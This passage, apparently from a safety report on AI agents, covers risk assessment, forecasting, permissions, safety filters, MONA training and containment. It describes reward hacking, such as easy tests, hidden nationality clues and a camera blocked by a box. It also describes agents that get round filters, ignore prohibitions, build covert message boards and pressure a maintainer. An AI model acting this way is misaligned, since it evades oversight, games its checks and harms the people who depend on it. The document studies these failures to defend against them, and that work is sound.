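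- **Customer records.** A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, learned to create and update records by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data. There were 24 training tasks and 6 new ones.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
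| Quadcopter | Safe (avoidance) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (handling) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's. For the other two, it is the squared difference from the teacher's action, relative to the size of that action and multiplied by 10,000. Compared with its error under the unsafe teacher, the quadcopter's error on new targets was about six times as large with the avoiding teacher and about eight times as large with the teacher that handled gusts.

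These figures measure how well the learner copied its teacher, not how much harm it did. A drone that copies the unsafe teacher perfectly will fly through the forbidden cubes, so the result does not support using unsafe teachers. The customer-records gap may also be smaller for commercial agents. The learner in that test was tiny and saw only examples of a teacher following the seven rules, never the rules themselves, and the scoring counted a correct warning as an error if it was worded differently.

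The training-task column matters most for testing. It shows almost no difference between the two learners for customer records, so a test on familiar tasks would not have revealed the gap. If the shop's agent has learned to stay out of the live database on last year's jobs, that record is only weak evidence that it will stay out on a new kind of job.

### Tests drawn from real use

Taking the test situations from deployment can bring *q* closer to *d*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

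The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the method was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a simple forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

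To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. This let them separate the effect of different conversations from the effect of an imperfect test environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that, for chat, an older model's conversations are a fair guide to the ones a newer model will have.

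It is less encouraging for agents. The new model writes a single reply, so it never has to deal with the consequences of that reply. The method therefore leaves out the exposure term, which made up about three quarters of the new version's risk in the web shop's comparison. (In preliminary tests on chat, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.)

Coding agents also need working tools, and Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast. They instead had another model simulate the tools' output, and gave it access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. When a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. But they note that the original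 run helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is also when its exposure changes most.

Logs have the same limit. *agent-risk* (2026) assesses changes to an agent before they take effect and examines which levels of risk are consistent with the existing logs. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 logged jobs and the new version would act exactly as the old one did in 940 of them. The logs show how those 940 would turn out. In the other 60, the new version acts differently, and the logs can't show what would have happened next. Without further runs, the failure rate could lie anywhere in a range six percentage points wide.

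### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this problem by estimating, for each test request, the probability that the model misbehaves, even if it didn't misbehave in the test. It then fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extends the curve to larger numbers of requests.

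The curve gives the highest probability as 10 to the power −*k*, where *k* is multiplied by the same fraction each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 0.1% (*k* = 3) and the worst of 1,000 has 1% (*k* = 2), the fraction is two thirds. The forecast for 10,000 requests is *k* = 1.33, or about 4.6%, and for 100,000 it is *k* = 0.89, or about 13%. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

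The forecast assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point for a chatbot that gets separate questions from many people, but an agent's next input is often the result of its last action. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

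The method could still help forecast rare first steps. In the invented example from July, a stuck agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. A developer who tested many stuck agents might forecast that step without seeing it. The forecast would not cover what later agents do once they find the board, because no request in the sample contains a message board.

### Tests that change as the agent acts

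*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 control policies for simulated robot arms that move objects around a table. It makes 22 kinds of change before a run starts and 20 kinds during the run. The timing of the changes during a run depends on what has happened in it so far. These changes lowered the average success rate by 26.5 percentage points.

Changes made before a run were often at least as damaging as changes made during it. But results for one kind poorly predicted results for the other, so a tester who had only one set could have misjudged the risk. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when an object's target location moved before the run, but 29.2% when it moved during the run. When the camera changed, the policy succeeded 6.3% of the time if the change came before the run and 60.8% if it came during the run.

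These tests can show whether a robot recovers when something goes wrong. But the testers wrote the list of changes, and a robot arm at a simulated table has few ways to get into other situations.

Keeping the situation fixed makes it easier to see what caused a result. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, recorded messages between language-model agents and gave the last agent in a team of four either the recorded message, a neutral one or none. On tasks that the agent could do safely without help, it broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the recorded message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. Only the message varied, so it must have caused the difference. But each agent made only one choice, from three options, and nobody reacted to it. Zhu says that the results don't estimate how often deployed agents fail.

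### Agents that rewrite themselves

The gap between test and deployment becomes a recurring problem when an agent edits its own instructions, code and tools, because every edit needs a new test. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when such an edit is safe to adopt, in the sense that it raises the agent's average reward on users' tasks. If reward runs from 0 to 1, the expected gain in deployment is at least

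χ − 2β − η_step − 2η_obs

where χ is the average gain that the tests certify, β is the chance that they certify too much, η_step is how far users' tasks shift between one version and the next, and η_obs is the largest difference between an agent's reward on test tasks and on real ones. That last difference counts twice because it can flatter the new version and understate the old one. Suppose the tests certify a gain of 5 points, with β at 0.5 points, a shift of 1 and a difference of 2. The guarantee is then 5 − 1 − 1 − 4 = −1, so the edit might make the agent worse.

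Cai and colleagues also consider the case where users change their requests in response to the new version. The guarantee then falls by up to the share of tasks that change. The developer needs an upper limit on that share before deployment, because data collected afterwards can't inform the decision to deploy.

Measuring the difference between test and real tasks also takes a lot of data. The method sorts tasks into types and compares how common each type is in the two sources. With 100 types and 10,000 tasks from each source, the margin of error at 95% confidence is nearly 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1.6 million tasks from each. The method also requires the agent to perform about equally well on all tasks of the same type, so it depends on a good list of types. And because the theory is about average reward, an edit that causes a very rare disaster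 could still pass.

The problem is worse when the agent writes its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports on models that wrote programs to play video games, along with tests for those programs. All 35 finished programs scored at least 0.70 on the models' own tests, but 15 played worse than random moves would have.

The methods differ in which of the four routes they can detect:

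| Method | Drift | Response | Selection | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted fixed tests | Only in situations the tester included | No | No | No |
| New replies to real conversations | How the model handles an older model's mistakes | Users' reactions to the older model | The first step only | The first step only |
| Forecasts of rare behaviour | A rare first mistake | No | A rare first step | A rare first step |
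| Robot tests that change during the run | Yes, within a run | Only changes the testers wrote | Only among what is on the table | Hardly |
| Frozen messages between agents | No | The effect of one message | One choice from three | No |
| Theory of self-modifying agents | If it happens within the test tasks | Yes, given a limit on it in advance | If the test tasks offer the same options | If the test tasks allow it |

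## How can exposure be rated and limited when the agent affects it?

If tests can't provide a reliable exposure figure, one option is to rate the agent without it. Warg and colleagues proposed this for automated vehicles. Their quantitative risk norm limits how often each kind of harm may happen across all situations.

### A budget for harm

The method has four steps.

1. The manufacturer sorts consequences into classes by severity. The example in the proposal has three classes of injury, up to fatal, and three classes of lesser trouble, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian.
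2. Each class gets a budget, which is the highest frequency at which that consequence may occur.
3. Analysts divide all conceivable incidents into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h.
4. They estimate how often each type leads to each class of consequence, and give each type a frequency limit that keeps every class within its budget.

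Let *f*ₖ be the frequency of incident type *k*, let *a*ⱼₖ be the share of those incidents that end in consequence class *j*, and let *F*ⱼ be the budget for that class. The condition is then

Σ *a*ⱼₖ *f*ₖ < *F*ⱼ for every class *j*

where the sum runs over all incident types. In an example from the proposal, 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The other figures in this table are invented, and all frequencies are per million hours.

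| | Frequency | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision under 10 km/h | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 to 70 km/h | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Budget | – | 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Moderate injuries are over budget. The manufacturer could fix this by reducing slow collisions to below about 2.7 per million hours, or by making the faster ones rarer. But staying within the totals isn't always enough. Warg and colleagues point out that people would hardly accept a car that stayed within its limit on deaths if everyone it killed was a child, even if children were harder for it to avoid.

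The car can meet its limits by braking better or by slowing down where pedestrians often cross, so nobody has to decide in advance how often it will need to brake hard. A list of collision types is also easier to complete than a list of situations, because there are far fewer kinds of collision than ways of getting into one.

For the web shop, the norm would limit the total risk *R*(π) separately for each class of harm. Suppose the limit for serious incidents is 0.003 per hour. The old version of the agent is within this limit at 0.0021, but the new version exceeds it at 0.004075.

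### What the norm demands of the evidence

Someone still has to show that the agent meets the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below *F* per hour takes about 3/*F* hours of testing without an incident, which is 1,000 hours for the shop. The old version meets the limit but has only a 12% chance of running that long without an incident, so an agent like it would usually need a longer test that allows a few incidents.

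Cars would need far more testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use an illustrative rate of 10 deaths per billion hours for human drivers. Showing by test driving alone that an automated car matches that rate would take about 300 million hours without a death. They call this the "approval trap" and avoid it by estimating failure rates for separate components and combining them in a model.

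An agent adds two difficulties. First, the shop may never notice orders that its agent deletes at night, whereas people usually notice a car crash. In the earlier example, an agent that did all its harm in poorly watched hours caused 0.001 units of harm per hour, but the shop noticed only 0.0002, so the agent would appear to meet a limit of 0.0005 while causing twice that. Second, the hours are evidence only about the policy that produced them, and a thousand copies running for one hour are weaker evidence than they seem if one copy's discovery can change what the others do.

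Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to a document that states how many deaths a manufacturer may cause, and reply that existing standards contain such figures implicitly. For example, Werling and colleagues calculate from the tables in ISO 26262 that level D allows about one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours.

### How BMW estimates exposure

Werling and colleagues describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. Like the risk norm, the method limits the total frequency of injuries. The car must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at every level of severity, by a safety margin.

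Unlike the risk norm, it works out that total from a list of scenarios, and it deliberately leaves the system's behaviour out of their description. For a brief scenario, the injury rate is

rate of the scenario × chance that the car reacts wrongly × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

Data from customers' cars can provide the rate of the scenario. In one worked example, whose numbers the report simplifies, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. This happens once every 50 hours. If the automated car never reacted, every case would end in a collision and 10% of collisions would cause a death, which gives 0.002 deaths per hour. To bring that down to one per billion hours, the car can fail in at most one of every 2 million such encounters.

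*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also multiplies exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario, then adds up the results over the operational design domain.

Engineers consider the system's behaviour again when they revise the design. In the blocked-lane example, a simulation of the finished concept gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, roughly seven times the rate human drivers cause in all scenarios combined. The car's own speed contributed most. Lowering its top speed would have made the product much less useful, so the engineers limited how much faster it may go than the traffic in the next lane. They had estimated the car's speed from fleet data, so this limit changed an input to their analysis.

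Treating scenario rates as given is reasonable here because the product makes few decisions as it stays in its lane and follows the car ahead. In another example, the engineers drop automatic lane changes because the required reliability looks unachievable. Werling and colleagues write that redefining the product like this usually reduces risk the most. They also acknowledge that the mix of scenarios may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves, so BMW monitors its fleet and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

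The comparison with human drivers still leaves one gap on the response route, because it excludes collisions that other road users cause and that the system could not have prevented. If drivers learn to cut in front of a cautious car, the comparison may exclude some of the resulting crashes.

A car can also check its risk against the norm while driving. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues have the car estimate how likely each kind of loss is where it is driving and choose a speed that keeps within the limits. When nobody is close behind, the car can brake harder for a pedestrian, so it can safely go faster. This replaces a single exposure figure for all roads with an estimate for the car's current surroundings, but it needs reliable statistics on how pedestrians and drivers behave.

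### Assuming the worst exposure

Analysts who distrust every exposure figure can rate each situation E4, so that only severity and controllability determine the level. The agent then can't invalidate the rating by entering a listed situation more often. But an agent gets no better rating for avoiding dangerous situations, and two agents can be ranked in the wrong order. For example, the new version of the shop's agent would be rated better than the old one because it does half as much harm in each dangerous situation, even though it has nearly twice as many incidents in actual use.

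Sometimes it is better to assume the worst about a system's behaviour. Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead, and suppose that the system never reacts. Even then, they estimate only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, a rate they accept without any countermeasure. This works because the car does not affect when trees fall. A message board that agents build themselves has no comparable rate that is independent of what the agents do.

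### When the threat depends on the defence

Counter-terrorism analysts had already met a hazard that reacts to how people rate it. Several methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack and so takes roughly the place of exposure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that it ignores correlations between its factors and treats an intelligent attacker's choice as a fixed probability. Attackers look for weak spots, so threat tends to be high where vulnerability is high, and multiplying the averages then gives too low a figure.

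*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how badly such estimates can fail. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking and picks the third. The two attacks ranked above it then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead picks whatever the experts rank highest, even a random ranking would come true.

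The problem remains if the estimates stay secret. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. An undefended success kills a million people. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, which suggests defending against B alone. But the attacker may first find out whether an attack would work. The expected deaths, calculated from their figures, are:

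| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both would work.) A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means defending against both. When the attacker's goals are clearer, Cox recommends two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm after that reply.

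This matters even when the agent isn't hostile. Suppose the shop's agent spends 2% of its time using the live database, because real data helps it finish jobs, and causes 0.1 incidents per hour of use. The shop blocks the database and expects to prevent 0.002 incidents per hour. The agent then finds the same data in the backup archive, where its mistakes are harder to repair and serious incidents occur at 0.15 per hour of use. If it spends 2% of its time there instead, the rate rises to 0.003 incidents per hour. If the shop had rated exposure only by how the agent spent its time before the block, it would have given the archive a rating of zero and left it unprotected.

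Brown and Cox accept ordinary probability estimates for hazards that strike at random, such as earthquakes. Drift is close to that case, since an agent's slips don't depend on what the shop has protected. Selection is closer to the attacker's choice, and two-level planning helps with it only if the shop knows what the agent is trying to achieve and which other routes it could find.

### Can anyone write a boundary for a general-purpose agent?

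A rating is easier to trust if the agent can reach fewer situations. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general. Without a defined domain, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for its risk to be assessed. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and she sees no reason to start with a harder task for AI.

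Her domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the points where harm or an attack can enter, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors combine these to look for hazards, and repeat the assessment for every intended use. The scheme would help the shop notice a hazard but not estimate how often it will occur, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to later research. Assessing each use separately can also miss an agent that switches uses in the middle of a job, for example from repairing a page to writing to customers about it.

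*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) deals with such movement by dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs". Each has a backup guard, a simple and well-tested safety system that doesn't rely on the AI. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward radar that triggers the brakes. On a motorway, it might be cameras that look further ahead and reduce speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching guard. The detector must be dependable too, or the car will get the wrong protection.

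The shop could build such a detector more easily than a carmaker could, because software can check whether a database connection is live and permits changes without interpreting a camera image. The guard might do nothing in the private copy and make a backup before each command on a live connection that permits changes. Situations that nobody has assigned to a micro-ODD are harder to handle. Bloomfield and Rushby would have a system disengage outside its permitted domains, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

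They are less hopeful about general-purpose models. When a system has a specific function, analysts can predict its hazards from that function and its surroundings, but a general-purpose model could have any function in any surroundings. Narrowing a model's function can also remove hazards. For example, a medical adviser doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons.

Permissions offer a partial way around the missing list. The shop can't list every situation its agent might get into, but it can list the servers, files and commands the agent may use and refuse everything else. Government guidance increasingly takes this approach:

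- On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which is aimed at organisations that build or use agents based on language models. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies among them, names privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than its operator intended, as one of the new risks. The agencies advise against broad or unrestricted access and recommend starting with low-risk tasks, as TechInformed reports.
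- Singapore's framework asks organisations to set limits while they are still planning a deployment. IMDA, the regulator that wrote it, suggests restricting an agent's tools and its access to outside systems. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, adds lists of approved services and checkpoints where a person must give approval.

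Starting with low-risk tasks limits the damage from early mistakes, but a month of work in the private copy provides little evidence about how the agent will behave in the live database.

Permissions can also combine in ways nobody intended. An agent allowed to read configuration files may find a password in one of them. If agents can write to a folder that other agents can read, they can use it as a message board. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and Mythos 5 used it to pressure a software maintainer. A list of approved download sites would have been a much tighter boundary, though an agent might still find a way to post on one of them.

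Enforcement falls mostly on whoever deploys the agent. The developer can train a model to respect limits but usually doesn't know which databases a customer will connect. The customer knows this but can't know how the next version of the model will behave. The guidance advises both but doesn't enforce any limits. A written domain also does little if only a sentence in the agent's instructions enforces it. In the replays of the July attack, Mythos 5 ignored a direct prohibition in 3 of 25 runs, whereas a server that doesn't accept the agent's password would block it every time.

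### Training an agent to limit its own visits

Developers can also build a limit on exposure into training. In a constrained decision process, the agent must earn as much reward as possible without exceeding a budget for something else. Let *r*(*s*) be the average reward in situation *s* and *c*(*s*) its cost, such as 1 when the live database is open and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that

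maximises Σ *d*(*s*) *r*(*s*) while keeping Σ *d*(*s*) *c*(*s*) ≤ *b*

With *b* = 0.05, the agent may have the database open for at most 5% of its steps. A developer could limit the time the agent spends in poorly watched situations in the same way, by setting *c*(*s*) to 1 − *m*(*s*).

A constraint can hold exposure at a chosen rate, which a simple penalty can't do reliably. In the earlier example, repairs passed 80% of the time with the live connection and 70% without it. If the developer subtracts less than 0.1 points for opening the connection, the best policy always opens it, and if the penalty is larger, the best policy never does. If a constraint instead limits the connection to 5% of jobs, the best policy opens it in exactly 5% and passes 70.5% of jobs overall. If some jobs gain more from live data than others, the agent learns to use the connection on those.

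The limit applies to an average. An agent can satisfy it by connecting briefly in every job, or by staying connected throughout one job in twenty, which may be far more dangerous. The limit also applies to training conditions, so if customers bring harder jobs, the same policy may open the database more often. Achiam and colleagues derived their limit on how far exposure can move, described earlier, to train agents under such constraints. That limit is loose, so keeping a policy change small guarantees little about exposure.

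### Safety filters and the situations they cause

A safety filter checks each action just before the agent takes it and changes any that would be unsafe. The automatic approval checks for coding agents are a simple kind of safety filter that can only allow or block an action.

Filters for robots often use a control barrier function, which measures the remaining margin of safety, such as the distance to an obstacle. The filter doesn't let the margin shrink faster than a fixed multiple of its current size. With a multiple of 2 per second, a robot arm 10 centimetres from a vase may approach it at up to 20 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 2 centimetres per second. Because the limit falls to zero as the distance does, the arm never touches the vase. The filter picks the action closest to the one the policy proposed among those that stay within the limit.

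The guarantee holds only if the robot perceives the obstacle correctly and can carry out the corrected movement. Even then, the filter changes where the robot goes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter's corrections can push a robot into positions its training did not cover, where the policy can no longer finish the task.

They tested this on a real robot arm with two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. It hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. The table shows how often the arm finished the task in 20 runs, whether or not it hit the obstacle.

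| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter, after training on varied paths | Filter, after training on avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

For π0.5, adding the filter almost eliminated success. GR00T N1.5 coped better, and its small gain on the sponge task amounts to one run.

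For the remedy shown in the last two columns, Huang and colleagues used the same number of demonstrations but had people guide the arm along several different paths, so the training data covered more of the places where a correction might send it. DAgger serves the same purpose but requires running the half-trained policy. The varied paths worked even when the demonstrations contained no obstacles, but the filter was still needed. Without it, the π0.5 policies trained on varied paths avoided a collision in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and in 50% with unfamiliar ones.

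A robot arm that gets lost in this way usually fails to finish, but a coding agent has more options. If a filter blocks its command to delete some records, the agent has an unfinished job and a refusal in its context, a situation that training may not have covered. It may report the problem or write a script that deletes the records in a way the filter doesn't check. The shop therefore needs to test what the agent does after the filter blocks a command, as well as how many dangerous commands the filter stops.

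### Short-sighted training with foresighted approval

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent's incentives, which filters and permissions leave as they were. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a job also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. For example, if live data helps a repair to pass, the agent becomes more likely to open the database again. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score from an overseer, who judges in advance whether the step looks like a good idea for the job as a whole. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

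They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA scored the tests on their own merits, and the model kept writing proper ones.
- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans, earning a reward for matching past decisions that were biased by nationality. Ordinary training led it to hide clues to nationality in the rewritten text. MONA prevented this.
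- **Boxes and a camera.** In a grid world, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, although its designers wanted only one. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent first blocked the camera with a box and then delivered more than one. With MONA, it delivered one box and left the camera alone.

The camera experiment is a small example of an agent creating a situation with weak oversight because training rewarded the result. MONA removed that incentive without requiring the overseer to recognise the trick. Context swapping, the remedy discussed earlier for agents that shape their own future inputs, also breaks the link between a step and its later benefit, but it has no overseer to encourage worthwhile preparation.

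How well MONA works depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If the overseer approves whatever led to good results in the past, the agent again has an incentive to use multi-step tricks. An overseer who can't see why a step is useful will discourage it, which makes the agent less capable than ordinary training would. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step. Developers could undo its effect by training several versions and keeping whichever finished the most jobs, because that selection would reward long-term results again, as it did in the experiments with population-based training. All three test settings are small, and the language models' tasks have only two steps, so it is uncertain how much usefulness an agent would lose on tasks with several hundred steps.

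### Removing access after July

The simplest measure is to remove access entirely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes the company made after a research model gained limited internet access. The company first paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

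An agent without a connection can't attack another company, either by mistake or by choice. But the agents in July were supposed to be isolated from one another too. A contained agent's exposure figure is an estimate of how often the containment fails, and the agent's own efforts can affect how often that happens. So it makes sense to use strong models to test the containment, provided they report what they find.

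A halt within 35 seconds also requires someone to order it. In July, the agents had been exchanging messages for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so faster detection would have mattered more than a faster halt.

The ban applies only to training, and customers will still connect the finished models to the internet. Like the filtered robot, a model that has never worked online may meet situations there that its training didn't cover. Training on recorded copies of websites could cover some of them, but the copies don't react to what the agent does.

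### Comparing the measures

Each measure depends on someone knowing something about the agent or its surroundings, and they differ in what that is.

| Measure | What it presupposes | Routes it covers | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative risk norm | People notice incidents, and the policy stays the same while they count | All four, if the count or model includes their effects | Little directly, but proof can delay release |
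| Worst exposure assumed | A full list of situations | Drift, response and selection within the list | Heavy safeguards even where the agent seldom goes |
| Two-level planning | Knowledge of the agent's goals and options | Selection, and any creation the planner foresees | Protection for routes the agent may never use |
| Domain enforced by permissions | No stray passwords or unforeseen combinations | Any route that needs the refused access | Jobs that need that access |
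| Constrained training | Countable situations, and training that resembles use | Drift and selection, on average | Jobs that would gain from more visits |
| Safety filter | A checkable definition of an unsafe action | The last step into a known hazard, by any route | Unfinished tasks, unless training covers the corrections |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge steps in advance | Selection and creation that pay off over several steps | Good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise |
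| No access | Containment that holds | Any route through the removed access | Everything that needs it |

Changing one measure also affects the evidence for the others. When the shop adds a filter or removes a password, the agent spends its time differently, so the incident count from before the change no longer applies. A shop that wants to use the risk norm therefore has to settle its permissions and filters before it starts counting incidents.
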